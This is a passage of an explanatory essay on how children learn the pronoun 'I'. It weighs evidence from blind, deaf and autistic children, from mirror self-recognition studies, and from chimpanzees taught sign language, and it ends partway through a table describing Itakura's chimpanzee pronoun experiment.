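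Missing information seems the safer explanation because it follows directly from what blind children can't see, whereas researchers have to infer a late self-concept from the children's play. But blindness also makes it harder to share attention with other people, and some blind children have damage to the brain's visual system, which can also delay language. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out Fraiberg and Adelson's view.

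### When "me" and "you" are points

In American Sign Language, a signer says "me" by pointing at her own chest and "you" by pointing at the person she is addressing. Babies begin to point at 8 to 10 months, so one might expect a deaf child with signing parents to get these pronouns right from the start.

Some deaf children nevertheless reverse pronouns. Laura Petitto reported in 1987 that two children learning sign language from birth signed "you" to mean themselves between 21 and 23 months. A child who does this might ask for juice for herself while pointing at her mother. Shield, Meier and Tager-Flusberg (2015), in *The Use of Sign Language Pronouns by Native-Signing Children with Autism*, mention two similar reports. A hearing child of deaf parents signed "mine" for "yours" between 21 and 24 months, and a deaf child signed "me" for "you" at 15 and 20 months. However, a case study of Greek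 Sign Language found no pronoun errors between the ages of one and three.

The usual interpretation is that these children treated the point as a fixed word. Lily sees people make the sign for "you" when they talk about her, so she takes it to be a sign for herself and stops treating it as a way to direct attention to whoever it points at. This is the same as the name explanation, which works surprisingly well even for a word that visibly points at someone else.

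Making this mistake also takes some skill. When Lily's mother signs "you", her finger moves towards Lily. To produce the same sign, Lily has to move her own finger away from her body, as her mother does. She has correctly matched her own movement to her mother's but given it the wrong meaning. A child who could not relate her own body to another person's would be unlikely to make this error.

There are too few reported cases to tell how common reversal is in sign. But the cases show that a child can reverse pronouns even when their form makes the reference obvious, so the arbitrary sound of "you" can't fully explain why hearing children do it.

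Deaf children who learn to speak face a different problem, which is that they overhear little of what other people say to each other. A girl with limited hearing may understand her father when he faces her but miss what he says to her mother across the room. On Oshima-Takane's account, such children should therefore have particular trouble with "you". In 1993 Oshima-Takane and two colleagues published a case study of a hearing-impaired child who confused the meanings of pronouns, though a single case can't establish the cause.

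### Deaf autistic children and the photograph

Shield and colleagues repeated the photograph test with deaf children to find out whether autistic children would use pronouns more readily if they could make them by pointing. They recruited 15 autistic children aged 5 to 14, all from families that used American Sign Language, and 18 typically developing deaf children of similar age. An experimenter used a tablet to photograph each child, held up the picture and asked in sign, "Who is this?" He then asked the same question about a picture of himself. One autistic child did not respond.

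| Response | Autistic children | Typically developing children |
|---|---|---|
| signed "me" for their own picture | 5 of 14 | 15 of 18 |
| gave only their name for their own picture | 9 of 14 | 3 of 18 |
| signed "you" for the experimenter's picture | 7 of 14 | 18 of 18 |
| reversed a pronoun | none | none |

The autistic children therefore preferred names about as strongly as the hearing autistic participants in the earlier experiments. They did so even though the signs for "me" and "you" point at the person meant, so the obscurity of spoken pronouns can't be the only reason hearing autistic children choose names. The experimenter's question included a point at the picture, so the children had just seen the kind of sign they could have used.

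Language skill explains part of the difference. Across both groups, children who understood more sign language were more likely to use the pronouns. Of the six autistic children with the highest language scores, four signed "me" and two gave only their names. The results were the same for the six typically developing children with the lowest scores. All six of these typically developing children signed "you" for the experimenter, but only four of the six autistic children did, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small sample.

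Autism may still affect how children use "me", because choosing the autistic children with the best language may have excluded those who found pronouns hardest. Shield and colleagues also point out that Jordan and Lee found autistic participants used names more than non-autistic participants with similar language skills.

Like Lee and his co-authors, they suspect that autistic children represent themselves differently. The typically developing children often smiled or laughed at their own picture and pointed emphatically at themselves, while the autistic children did not. But a child may recognise herself without finding the picture funny or exciting.

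The children's ordinary conversation counts more strongly against the idea of a missing self. The researchers analysed the signing of 14 of the autistic children during assessments that averaged about 46 minutes. Two children with good language had given only their names in the photograph test, but here the 14-year-old girl used "me" or "my" 57 times and the 11-year-old boy 52 times. None of the children spontaneously called themselves by name. Some of them preferred a name for a photograph, for whatever reason, but they did not need to avoid "me" when talking about themselves.

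Parents described a similar mixture. Of the 14 who answered a questionnaire, eight said that their autistic child sometimes used his or her own name sign, or had in the past. Four of them said that the child had since learned to use pronouns. All five parents who used the name sign when talking to their child were among these eight. The parents of the other three children didn't use it, so copying parents can't account for every case.

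The sign language experiment rules out one explanation of why autistic children avoid pronouns, but it can't separate the effects of autism, language skill and how adults talk to the children. The Transmitter's headline, *Sign language study solves autism's pronoun mystery*, therefore overstated the result.

### Palms turned the wrong way

Shield and colleagues found only two possible pronoun reversals in the deaf autistic children's recorded conversations, fewer than 1 per cent of the pronouns. They suggest that the form of the signs may prevent the mistake. A child who copies a spoken "you" exactly calls herself "you", but a child who copies the sign as it looks to her, with the finger coming towards her, points at herself, which means "me".

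A child who copies signs this way should get other signs wrong too. Signers spell English words with a handshape for each letter, usually with the palm facing the person they are talking to.

| What the child observes | What happens if she copies it as it sounds or looks to her |
|---|---|
| an adult calls her "you" in speech | she calls herself "you", which is wrong |
| an adult points at her to sign "you" | she points at herself, which is right |
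| an adult spells a letter with the palm facing her | she spells it with the palm facing herself, which is wrong |

Some autistic signers do make the third kind of copy. *Learning an Embodied Visual Language* describes an early study in which three autistic children turned the palm the wrong way in 72 of 179 fingerspelled letters, while 12 typically developing deaf children never did so. Hearing autistic children sometimes make a similar mistake when they imitate a wave, turning the palm toward themselves.

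*Are palm reversals the pronoun reversals of sign language?* tested this idea with a larger group. The researchers asked 17 autistic and 24 typically developing signers, aged 5 to 14, to fingerspell 15 printed words such as "ball" and "desk". The autistic children reversed the palm in 6.7 per cent of letters on average, and the others in 0.6 per cent. The letters G and H normally face the signer, so a child might turn a neighbouring letter the same way by accident. At least 64 of the autistic children's 87 reversals had no such explanation. One boy turned every letter of "ball" towards himself but spelled both Ls in "doll" correctly.

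Like pronoun reversal, these errors were inconsistent and came from a minority of the autistic children. Three of the 17 made 79 of the 87 errors, and ten made none. The errors can also disappear, as they did for a boy who reversed 19 of 28 letters at five and none of 69 at nine.

If palm reversal came from trouble understanding other people, the children who did it most should have scored worse on tests of that ability. The five who reversed two or more letters understood less sign language than the other autistic children, but did not differ significantly from them in predicting what someone with a false belief would do, or in working out how a toy looked to a person across the table. With only five children, the researchers could have missed a real difference, but the result does not support explanations, such as Wechsler's, that rely on understanding other people's minds.

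Leivada, Kambanaros and Grohmann (2017), in *The Locus Preservation Hypothesis*, connect the palm errors with the photograph test. They note that autistic children who reverse pronouns also use them correctly at the same stage of development, and infer that the children's grammar is intact. They attribute the reversals to a more general cognitive difference, which they describe as a less secure sense of "me". Their argument about grammar is good, but correct pronouns are equally good evidence that a child can tell who she is.

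A child who spells a letter with the palm towards her face may only have copied what she saw, without allowing for the fact that she and the signer face opposite ways. An adult who learns a dance from a teacher facing him may step left when he should step right for the same reason, even though he has a sense of himself.

It is still unclear whether such copying explains why deaf autistic children so rarely reverse pronouns. The two possible reversals came from a boy who echoed most of what people signed to him. When the examiner signed "you tell", he signed "you tell" back, pointing at the examiner. When the examiner asked whether he liked "to play with me", he echoed the last sign by pointing at himself. If he had copied the signs as they looked to him, he would have pointed at himself the first time and at the examiner the second. Neither sign fits the proposed explanation, though two signs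 from one boy are weak evidence against it.

Another possibility is that these children were too old to show many reversals, although some had the language skills of much younger children. *Comparison of Diagnostic Profiles of Deaf and Hearing Children* adds to the uncertainty because it reports only small, non-significant differences in pronoun reversal between deaf and hearing autistic children. But it included both children who spoke and children who signed, so it doesn't show whether the deaf children's reversals occurred in speech or in sign.

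Hearing children of deaf parents, who often learn a spoken and a signed language together, could provide better evidence. If one habit of copying makes children call themselves "you" in speech and turn their palms the wrong way in sign, the same child should make both errors. Two of the three children who made most of the palm errors were hearing children of deaf parents, but the researchers had not studied their speech.

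## Whether self-recognition and talk about minds come before pronouns

Comparing autistic, blind and deaf children with other children hasn't settled whether children must be self-aware before they learn "I". Researchers can also follow individual toddlers and note which ability each one shows first. If "I" requires some form of self-awareness, no child should use it correctly before she has that form.

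### What a requirement predicts

Suppose a psychologist gives every child in a nursery a test of self-awareness and notes who uses "I" correctly. If using "I" correctly requires self-awareness and the test is perfect, no child who fails the test should use "I" correctly.

| | Doesn't yet use "I" correctly | Uses "I" correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the test | possible | should never happen |
| Passes the test | possible | possible |

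A correlation only shows that children who pass a self-recognition test are more likely to use "I", not that they passed the test first. The number of teeth a child has would also correlate with pronoun use, because both increase with age. A difference in average age doesn't establish the order for each child either. If children pass the test at 18 months on average and start saying "I" at 21 months, a quarter of them could still have said "I" first.

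The psychologist therefore has to look for children who use "I" but fail the test. One clear case would refute the claim that children must pass it before they can use "I", but finding none is weaker support than it seems, because a small study could miss such children by chance. Suppose that 70 per cent of 20-month-olds pass the test, half use "I", and the two abilities are independent. We would expect 15 per cent of the children (0.3 × 0.5) to use "I" and fail. A study of ten children would have about a 20 per cent chance (0.85¹⁰) of including no such child, and a study of 20 would have about a 4 per cent chance.

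Even if every child showed self-awareness before saying "I", that wouldn't prove that learning the word requires it. Children can sit up before they say "I", but nobody thinks they need to sit up to learn the word. It would help to know whether children whose self-awareness develops late also say "I" late when the rest of their language is on schedule. Fraiberg and Adelson believed this was true of Kathie.

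### The mark test with toddlers

Most researchers look for a self-concept with Gallup's mirror test, adapted for children. A parent pretends to wipe the child's nose and secretly leaves a coloured spot on it. The child passes if she then looks in a mirror and touches her own nose. About half of infants in Western cultures pass by 18 months and almost all by 24 months, according to *How does the developing mind construct a self?* (Southgate, 2026).

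Experiments make it less likely that a child touches her nose without recognising herself. Edison's *The Development of Visual Self-Recognition in Infancy* describes a study in which no infant touched their face when they saw their reflection without a mark. Some infants have wiped their own faces after seeing a mark on somebody else. But in a 1983 experiment with television pictures, children aged 18 months or older touched their noses when they saw themselves with a mark and rarely did so when they saw another marked infant.

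Southgate takes passing as a sign that a child has a self-concept, though perhaps only a basic one. The child may be able to think of herself as something that perceives and that others can perceive, without yet having any idea of her character or past.

Blind people say "I", so recognising oneself in a mirror can't be necessary for using the word. The mirror test is relevant to learning "I" only if passing it shows that a child has a self-concept that sighted and blind children both need.

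### Do toddlers recognise themselves before they say "I"?

Psychologists often cite *Development of Self-Recognition, Personal Pronoun Use, and Pretend Play* (Lewis and Ramsay, 2004) for a link between the mirror test and pronouns in the second year. Southgate reports that children in this study who recognised themselves were more likely to use personal pronouns. Smolík and Chromá (2022), in *About me, you and her*, add that the study also linked pronouns with pretend play, and point out that such studies generally did not control for how advanced the children's language was.

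The connection with pretend play suggests that something more general may be developing. A boy can hold a banana to his ear and say "hello" without recognising himself. At around 18 months, children also start learning words much faster and sorting objects into complete groups. So self-recognition, pretend play and pronoun use could appear together without any of them depending on the others.

Edison's thesis gives better evidence about order because it follows individual children. Edison tested ten toddlers every two weeks between the ages of 15 and 23 months, and another 90 children once each. The children took the mirror test and tried to pick out their own photograph from three, and their mothers reported whether they used first-person pronouns. Eight of the ten toddlers and 86 per cent of the larger group fitted a single order, in which children recognised themselves in the mirror, then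 used pronouns, then identified their photograph. The published version, *Variability in the early development of visual self-recognition* (Courage, Edison and Howe, 2004), also reports that mirror self-recognition came first.

This is a strong tendency, but if self-recognition were required for pronouns, no child would use pronouns before passing the mirror test. Edison's percentages don't separate children who did so from any who broke the order by finding their photograph before using pronouns, which would be compatible with the requirement. Edison also chose this order after seeing the children's results. The order expected from earlier research, which put pronouns last and included a task of finding a toy seen in the mirror, fitted only 53 per cent of the larger group.

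The pronoun measure is also too loose to test whether children must recognize themselves before they can use pronouns. A mother could report "mine" even if her daughter used it only as a cry to keep hold of a toy. And a child could pass the mirror test by saying something like "my nose" instead of touching the spot. That is a reasonable sign of self-recognition, but it means that a pronoun could count as evidence of the ability that was supposed to come before pronouns.

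The children's performance on the mirror test was unstable too. One boy touched his nose at 15½ months, then only stared at his reflection or looked embarrassed for several sessions, and did not pass consistently until 19 months. If Edison had tested him only once, at 17 months, and his mother had reported that he said "me", he would have looked like an exception to the requirement that self-recognition come before pronouns.

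| Ability in the ten children | Average age |
|---|---|
| first pass on the mirror test | 17.1 months |
| three passes in a row | 19.1 months |
| first reported pronoun | about 20 months |

The age for pronouns is inferred from Edison's comparison with the larger group. By that estimate, self-recognition came about three months before pronouns if a single pass is enough to show it, and only about one month before if not.

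Repeated testing may have widened the gap. Edison found that the ten children recognised themselves earlier than children tested only once, but did not use pronouns earlier. If a lack of self-recognition had been delaying their pronouns, recognising themselves earlier should have led them to use pronouns earlier. However, the practice may only have taught them what to do in front of a mirror. Edison also compared the average age at which the ten children recognised themselves with the age by which three-quarters of the others had done so, so the ten would probably have looked early even if practice had made no difference.

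Researchers could test this better by recording pronoun use in children who recognise themselves early for some other reason. The Sector's *That's me in the mirror!* describes a study in which children who touched their faces more frequently recognised themselves about two months earlier than is typical. If these children didn't also start saying "I" earlier, a lack of self-recognition probably isn't what delays "I" in most toddlers, although they might still need self-recognition to say it.

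### What the mirror test misses

A child may recognise herself in the mirror without touching the spot on her nose. In Edison's larger group, 60 per cent of the 18-month-olds passed by the usual standard, but 90 per cent did if children who stared at their reflection without touching the spot also counted. Edison suspected that many of the starers had recognised themselves but didn't know how to react, or didn't mind the spot. In a 1996 experiment, Jens Asendorpf and his colleagues first had children wipe a spot off a doll's nose, so they knew what to do. This cut the number of unclear cases by more than half.

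Children in some parts of the world fail the mark test far more often. Broesch, Callaghan and colleagues (2011), in *Cultural Variations in Children's Mirror Self-Recognition*, gave a simplified version of the test to 82 Kenyan children aged between 18 months and six years. Only two passed, according to *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, a study of birds that cites the result. Broesch's team also tested 133 children aged three and four in Fiji, Saint Lucia, Grenada and Peru. *Cultural differences in self-awareness* (2012) reports that hardly any children reached for the mark in several of the non-Western places. It also describes a study of children aged 16 to 21 months in which more passed in cities in Germany and India than in rural India and Cameroon.

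Lack of experience with mirrors doesn't seem to explain all of this. Edison found no difference between toddlers with more and less exposure to mirrors at home. In a 1986 study, children who lived in tents without mirrors in rural Israel recognised themselves at about the same age as city children, though critics replied that the children in tents could have seen themselves in hubcaps and car bumpers.

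Broesch and colleagues suggest that the mirror-test failures come from differences in how much cultures encourage children to act independently, rather than from a lack of self-recognition. Scientific American's *Kids (and Animals) Who Fail Classic Mirror Tests* also says that these children can probably separate themselves psychologically from other people.

This reading is plausible, but it makes the mark test hard to use as evidence that saying "I" requires a self-concept. Six-year-olds everywhere speak fluently, so the Kenyan six-year-olds had presumably been using first-person forms for years. If the test really measured a self-concept, those who failed it would be counterexamples to the requirement. A defender of the requirement can reply that the test missed their self-concept, but could say the same about any Western toddler who says "I" and fails, and then no result on the mark test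 could refute the requirement.

Southgate thinks the cultural differences are partly real. In her theory, a baby's heartbeat changes when somebody looks into the baby's eyes, and the baby feels the change in her own body. Later, when the baby expects people's gaze to have a target, she links this feeling to the unseen target of a gaze directed at her, and so begins to form a concept of herself. Langfur also appeals to an unseen target, but to explain the simplest self-awareness rather than a self-concept. If Southgate is right, infants who experience less eye contact should form a self-concept later. She cites a study in which mutual eye contact at three months predicted mirror self-recognition at 18 to 20 months.

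If that theory is right and "I" requires a self-concept, children in communities with little face-to-face eye contact should be late to use first-person forms correctly, even if they learn other words on time. Comparing pronoun use across these communities would test this requirement better than giving the mark test to more Western toddlers.

### Remembering one's own toys

Mirror self-recognition seems to go with a change in how toddlers think about things that belong to them. Adults usually remember information better if it concerns them. *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy* (Grosse Wiesmann, Rothmaler and colleagues, 2025) looked for the beginnings of this effect in 73 Danish children aged about 18 months.

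Each child sat in front of two boxes, one for herself and one for a puppet called Sven. An experimenter showed her 16 unfamiliar handmade objects, said whether each was for her or for Sven, and put it in the right box. The child then saw a picture of each object beside a slightly altered version while a camera tracked her eyes. The researchers calculated a score for each kind of object:

(time looking at the original − time looking at the altered version) / total looking time

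A score of zero means that she looked equally at both, so there is no sign that she remembered the original.

| | Child's own objects | Sven's objects |
|---|---|---|
| 34 children who passed the mirror test | 0.044 | −0.049 |
| 37 children who failed it | 0.012 | 0.057 |

The children who failed the mirror test remembered only Sven's objects. Those who passed remembered their own objects better than his, though their memory for their own was not reliably above zero. This difference between the groups was about four times as likely if mirror self-recognition was related to the effect of ownership as if it was not. The two groups were similar in age, averaging 18.8 and 19.0 months. In a second experiment, 82 children aged 20 to 40 months, nearly all old enough to recognise themselves, remembered their own objects but not the other character's.

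Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues also asked parents whether the children used their own names or first-person pronouns. They found no evidence that using either was related to memory, and they suggest that talking about oneself depends more on learning language than on forming a self-concept.

The first experiment doesn't support this claim for pronouns. Its result was almost equally likely whether or not pronouns are related to the ownership effect, so it favors neither possibility. The results for names, and for pronouns in the second experiment, were about two and a half times as likely if there is no relation, which is only weak evidence against one.

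The experimenter's wording may also have affected what the children remembered. She used Sven's name for his toys but told the child "this toy is for you" for the child's own. A child who did not yet understand "you" might have remembered Sven's toys better because she knew more clearly whose they were. The boxes gave her other clues, and she had a chance to play with toys from her own box before the test. But the researchers recorded whether the children said first-person pronouns, not whether they understood "you", so they can't rule this explanation out. The experiment makes it more credible that the mirror test measures something about how a child thinks of herself, but it does not show whether that develops before she learns to say "I".

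### Words for wanting, seeing and thinking

If pronouns depend on understanding people's minds, children's talk about minds should develop ahead of their pronouns. Smolík and Chromá looked for this in recordings of 12 English-speaking children between the ages of 20 months and three years. In each recording they counted how many different words a child used for mental states, such as "see", "sad", "want" and "think", and how many different pronoun forms. The four first-person forms were "I", "me", "my" and "mine".

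They then tested whether the variety of mental-state words in one recording predicted the variety of pronouns in the next, allowing for age, average sentence length and the pronouns the child was already using.

| Pronouns in the next recording | Strength of prediction |
|---|---|
| first person | 0.13 |
| second person | 0.24 |
| third person | 0.14 |

The first figure means that if a child's variety of mental-state words were one standard deviation higher, her later variety of first-person forms would be 0.13 standard deviations higher, other things being equal. Pronouns did not predict later mental-state words. Smolík and Chromá conclude that understanding other people supports the learning of pronouns.

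This doesn't mean that children said "think" before they said "I". A girl who used "I" in every recording could have contributed to the result by starting to use "mine". The counts also couldn't distinguish correct pronouns from reversed ones. So the study is evidence of an influence on how children's pronoun systems grow, but it can't show that any child needed to understand minds before using "I" correctly.

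Self-awareness doesn't easily explain why "she" was as closely tied to earlier talk about minds as "I" was. This result suggests that children who understand people better become better at talking about people in general. Wechsler would expect mind-reading to matter more for saying "you" than for saying "I", which matches the figures. But on his theory, saying "I" shouldn't need mind-reading at all.

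The link also disappears if one counts every use of the words instead of the number of different words. Smolík and Chromá think that total counts depend too much on what a child happens to be talking about. Their objection is reasonable, but the conclusion is then based on one way of counting words and a sample of 12 children.

### Seeing from another position

In Loveland's 1984 study, the two-year-olds who passed every test of spatial perspective made no pronoun errors. This suggests that the spatial ability is enough for correct pronoun use, or goes along with whatever is enough, but it doesn't show that children need the ability. To show that, Loveland would have had to find that every child who used the pronouns correctly also passed the tests.

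Xavier and colleagues report that Loveland stressed both spatial understanding and seeing different speakers interact, which helps a child understand how perspectives shift. On this view, Lily learns from her parents' conversation at breakfast partly because she can grasp that the table looks different from her father's chair. This requires her to be aware of her own position and his, but she need not think of herself as a person with a past or a character.

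### Could learning language explain the links?

A child who is learning language quickly will probably have more pronouns, more words for mental states and more ways to understand what an experimenter wants. In Edison's larger group, children who passed the mirror test said 140 different words on average, compared with 74 for those who failed, but those who passed were also older.

To separate language from age, Edison compared children who passed the self-recognition test unusually early, at 15 to 17 months, with those who were still failing at 21 to 23 months. The younger group averaged 76 words and the older group 202, but the difference was not statistically significant. Edison inferred that language and self-recognition develop together. If anything, the averages suggest that a child's vocabulary can grow a good deal without self-recognition.

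Smolík and Chromá dealt with the problem better, by controlling for sentence length. But sentence length measures grammar more than vocabulary. A child who is learning many new words of every kind could add "think" one month and "mine" the next. To rule this out, they would need to show that mental-state words predict pronouns better than, say, words for animals do.

The timing of French pronouns is a clearer sign that language itself affects when children use these words. According to the research that Xavier and colleagues review, French children use subject pronouns such as "je" ("I") by age two but don't produce object pronouns more regularly until about three. A child who knowingly calls herself "je" already has the self-awareness she needs for "me", so if self-awareness were the only obstacle, she should start using both words at the same time.

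Children go on having trouble with the grammar of pronouns for years. In the comic-strip study, Xavier and colleagues also asked the schoolchildren to make up what each character would say. The children did worse at this than at working out who was speaking, and were still improving after the age of ten. Most of their difficulties involved direct objects, which they often left out of sentences with two objects. In French, "Peter throws it to you" is "Pierre te le lance", with both pronouns before the verb. A missing self-concept can't plausibly explain these children's mistakes, and it may not explain some of the mistakes two-year-olds make either.

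General language growth could explain much of the link between pronouns and mirror self-recognition, since most of the studies that found this link did not control for language. It explains less of the link between pronouns and mental-state words.

### Which kinds of self-awareness come first

Infants are aware of their own bodies well before they learn pronouns. In a 1985 experiment that Edison describes, five-month-olds could tell a live video of their own moving legs from a video that didn't match their movements, even when they couldn't see their legs directly. They must have been comparing what they saw with what they felt. Rochat (2003) argues that infants have an implicit sense of themselves from birth, which both sides of the dispute can accept.

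Mirror self-recognition usually comes before pronouns in Western toddlers, but researchers have not shown this for every child. Talk about minds predicts how the pronoun system expands, and spatial perspective-taking accompanies correct pronoun use, but neither finding shows that these abilities must come before pronouns.

Children seem to develop some parts of a self-concept after they start saying "I". In 1996 Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues showed children a picture of themselves with a sticker in their hair and watched whether they reached up to remove it. Edison reports a dramatic improvement between children aged 35 to 40 months and children aged 41 to 46 months. By then most children have been saying "I" for over a year. A younger three-year-old may fail because she doesn't connect the girl in the picture with herself now, although she might also assume the sticker has since fallen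 off.

*A longitudinal study of the emerging self* (Kristen-Antonow, Sodian and colleagues, 2015) followed children from nine months to four years and tested this kind of delayed self-recognition at the end. The best predictor of delayed self-recognition was how the children had responded at 12 months when somebody imitated them. Mirror self-recognition at 24 months and verbal intelligence explained some of the remaining differences. Locke's idea of a person included the ability to think of oneself as the same at different times. If these tests measure that ability, children can say "I" long before they have it.

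## Apes taught signs for "I", "me" and "you"

Nearly every child who becomes self-aware also grows up among people who talk to her, so studies of toddlers can't easily separate the effects of self-awareness from those of hearing language. Chimpanzees can recognise themselves in mirrors, but have no words unless people teach them. From the 1960s onwards, researchers taught several apes signs or symbols, including ones for "me" and "you". If a lack of self-awareness is the main obstacle to learning "I", a self-aware chimpanzee should learn it fairly easily once she is learning other words.

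### A symbol for oneself

In *What Might Be Learned from Studying Language in the Chimpanzee?* (1976), Terrace and Bever suggested that human language may require "the ability to symbolize oneself". They thought other animals have the ingredients of language, since many learn to respond to symbols, combine smaller actions into larger ones, and adjust their behaviour to their rank in a group. In their view, these abilities become language only when an animal learns that it can refer to itself. It can then think abstractly about its relations with others, which gives it a reason to combine symbols.

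Some philosophers say that a learner needs self-awareness to use "I". Terrace and Bever had a different claim, that a learner needs something like "I" to acquire the rest of language. They assumed chimpanzees were self-aware because they thought the animals' behavior with mirrors had shown a concept of self. They planned to give a young male chimpanzee called Nim a symbol for this concept by raising him among people who used American Sign Language.

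They found no such symbol in two earlier chimpanzees: Sarah, who used plastic chips as words, and Lana, who pressed symbols on a keyboard. Lana's sequences included "Please machine give Lana M & M", but she could have learned this as a routine for getting sweets, without understanding that the "Lana" symbol stood for her.

The evidence from Washoe, the first chimpanzee to learn signs, was "at best equivocal". Her trainers translated one of her signs as "sorry", which might have described her own feelings. Terrace and Bever suspected she was asking for reassurance, as Nim did when he signed "hug" after biting somebody too hard.

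### What chimpanzees do with mirrors

Gordon Gallup's 1970 experiment provided the evidence that chimpanzees have a concept of self. Itakura, in *霊長類における｢自己｣* ("The 'Self' in Primates"), writes that Gallup first put a large mirror in front of the cage. At first the chimpanzees threatened their reflections or made friendly gestures, as if facing another animal. From about the third day, they used the mirror to pick dirt off parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see and to remove things from their mouths.

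Gallup then marked the chimpanzees' faces with a dye that they couldn't smell or feel. They touched the marks significantly more often when they had a mirror than when they didn't.

The chimpanzees had clearly connected the reflection with their own bodies, but an experiment with Japanese monkeys suggests that making this connection may not require a self-concept. These monkeys don't normally pass the mark test. Itakura trained some of them to reach for things they could see only in a mirror, such as a piece of apple in one of three boxes. After the training, these monkeys touched the dye, though less clearly than Gallup's chimpanzees.

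Itakura then used a thin stick to attach an artificial flower to each monkey's collar, so that the flower hung behind the animal and moved with it. The trained monkeys ignored the flower when there was no mirror and grabbed it when there was one. Untrained monkeys wearing a flower treated their reflection as another monkey.

The training had taught the monkeys to match the movements they felt with the movements they saw, and they applied this skill to a new object. The robot Nico recognised its arm in a similar way. Gallup's chimpanzees needed no such training, which may mean they understood more. But the mark test alone doesn't show that the chimpanzees could think of themselves as one individual among others, so Terrace and Bever may have credited Nim with more self-awareness than he had.

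### How Nim used "me"

Nim lived with people from the age of two weeks. His teachers signed to one another as well as to him, so he could have seen them call each other "you". In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979), Terrace, Petitto and colleagues reported more than 19,000 sign combinations that he made between the ages of 18 and 35 months. His most common two-sign combinations were "play me", which his teachers recorded 375 times, "me Nim" (328) and "tickle me" (316).

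He used "me" much as he used his own name. The table counts his two-sign combinations of either word with a verb such as "tickle", "hug" or "give".

| | "me" | "Nim" |
|---|---|---|
| after the verb ("tickle me", "tickle Nim") | 515 | 283 |
| before the verb ("me tickle", "Nim tickle") | 98 | 60 |

Nim put "me" after the verb 84 per cent of the time and his own name 83 per cent. He also used the two together, as in "play me Nim", his most frequent three-sign combination. He could therefore have been using "me" as a second name for himself.

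Some toddlers also use several words for themselves, as Naima did with "I" and "you", so this doesn't show that Nim lacked self-awareness. But the counts don't show that he had learned the speaker rule either. Whenever Nim signed "me" correctly, it referred to Nim, just as a name would have. To find out whether he had learned the rule or was using "me" as a name, the researchers would have had to test whether he took a teacher's "me" to mean the teacher.

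Nim's use of "you" is only slightly more informative. In combinations that seemed to name an object and the person acting on it, he signed "you" for the person in 35 cases, about three-quarters of the total. He may have understood that "you" refers to the person addressed. But signers make the word by pointing, and an ape can learn to point at whoever is holding a banana without learning that rule. Similarly, he might have pointed at his chest after signing "tickle" because he wanted to be tickled there.

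### Copying and prompting

Terrace and his colleagues at first thought the regular order of Nim's signs might reflect a simple grammar. They changed their minds after transcribing three and a half hours of video. When Nim signed directly after a teacher, 39 per cent of his utterances repeated some or all of the teacher's signs and added nothing, compared with 18 per cent for children at a similar stage. Nim also often signed while his teacher was still signing, which children rarely do.

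One series of photographs shows Nim signing "me hug cat" to his teacher. While he signs "me", she is signing "you". Both signs point at Nim. If he was responding to her, he may have switched the pronoun correctly, but he could also have made the right sign by copying hers as it looked to him, with the finger coming towards him, or by pointing where she pointed. The photographs don't show whose sign began first.

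But copying can't fully explain Nim's use of "me". It was one of the few signs he added to his teachers' utterances, along with "Nim", "you", "hug" and "eat". Terrace and his colleagues point out that these signs fit almost any situation and so add no information. Nim may have learned that signing "me" was useful whenever he wanted something.

Washoe's pronouns raise similar doubts. *How Animals Communicate* reports that she put "you" before "me" in over 90 per cent of the samples. At first she usually signed both pronouns before the action, and later she signed the action between them. Her trainers, Allen and Beatrix Gardner, were reluctant to call this grammar because she might have been imitating the order her human companions preferred.

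When Terrace and his colleagues examined a film of Washoe, they found that all 35 of her combinations followed a similar utterance or a prompt from a trainer. In the best-known example, she signed "baby in my drink" about a doll in her cup. Her trainer had been pointing at the doll and the cup, and Washoe signed only "my drink" without a prompt between the signs. The sign translated as "my" had the same form as the one translated elsewhere as "me". Washoe may simply have been asking for the doll.

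Another exchange in the film is better evidence about pronouns. Beatrix Gardner signed "eat me" and then "more me", and Washoe fed her. If Washoe had taken "me" to be a name for herself, we would expect her to have eaten the food. But Washoe could have fed Gardner because Gardner looked as if she wanted some, so a single exchange can't show that Washoe understood the pronoun.

A chimpanzee named Lucy signed "tickle Lucy" when she wanted someone to tickle her, and if her companion signed "Lucy tickle", she tickled the companion. This suggests that she could distinguish between doing something and having it done to her, and connect both with a sign for herself. But her name referred to her whoever used it, so she didn't have to consider who was signing, as she would have with "me" or "you".

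To rule out cues when testing other words, the Gardners showed Washoe slides of objects that the person judging her signs couldn't see. She named 53 out of 99 correctly, when guessing would have given about three. A similar test for "me" would have needed different people to sign it and a response from Washoe that showed whom she thought they meant.

Researchers can no longer test Washoe or Nim. Kovac (2026) reports in *Meet Tatu and Loulis* that only two of the signing chimpanzees from that period remain.

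### What became of the hypothesis

Terrace and Bever had hoped to find out whether having a symbol for itself would be enough for a chimpanzee raised among people to learn human language. "Me" or "Nim" appears more than 2,600 times in Nim's 25 most common two-sign combinations alone. Yet the average length of his utterances did not grow between the ages of 26 and 45 months, and Terrace and his colleagues concluded that he had no grammar. So either a symbol for oneself isn't enough for learning language, or Nim's signs "me" and "Nim" weren't really symbols for himself.

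Terrace later doubted that Nim had learned words at all. Terrace's *In the Beginning Was the "Name"* (1985) argued that researchers had concentrated on grammar and neglected a more basic ability, using a word to refer to something and not just to get it. Miles, who taught signs to an orangutan called Chantek, reported that 37 per cent of the animal's utterances were spontaneous, but Terrace objected that Chantek still seemed to sign only to make requests. Terrace's *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language* says that chimpanzees "can't even learn words".

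If that is right, Nim's "me" was a gesture that helped him get food and games, not an early first-person pronoun. It may still have been connected with some self-awareness, since he wanted the tickling for himself. He would have lacked the general ability to name things, which he would need for "cup" as well as "me".

The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that self-awareness is necessary for learning "I". But if Terrace and Bever were right that chimpanzees already have a concept of self, having one is far from enough to learn the word, even with years of teaching.

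### A choice between two photographs

In 1992, Itakura published an experiment in which nobody could mistake a name for a pronoun. He trained a female chimpanzee to use four symbols, for "I", "you", "he" and "she". She had already learned to name photographs of familiar people, chimpanzees and an orangutan by pressing a letter for each, and to choose the right photograph for a given letter.

In the new task, she and an experimenter each had a key for starting a conversation. Each trial went as follows:

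1. One of the two keys lit up, and its owner pressed it. That individual counted as the speaker.
2. A symbol for a pronoun appeared on one screen.
3. Two photographs appeared side by side on another screen.
4. The chimpanzee touched the photograph of whoever the pronoun referred to.

The right choice depended on sex for "he" and "she", regardless of who had pressed the key, but on both the symbol and the speaker for "I" and "you".

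| Who pressed the key | Symbol | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|
| chimpanzee | "I" | chimpanzee |
| experimenter | "I" | experimenter |
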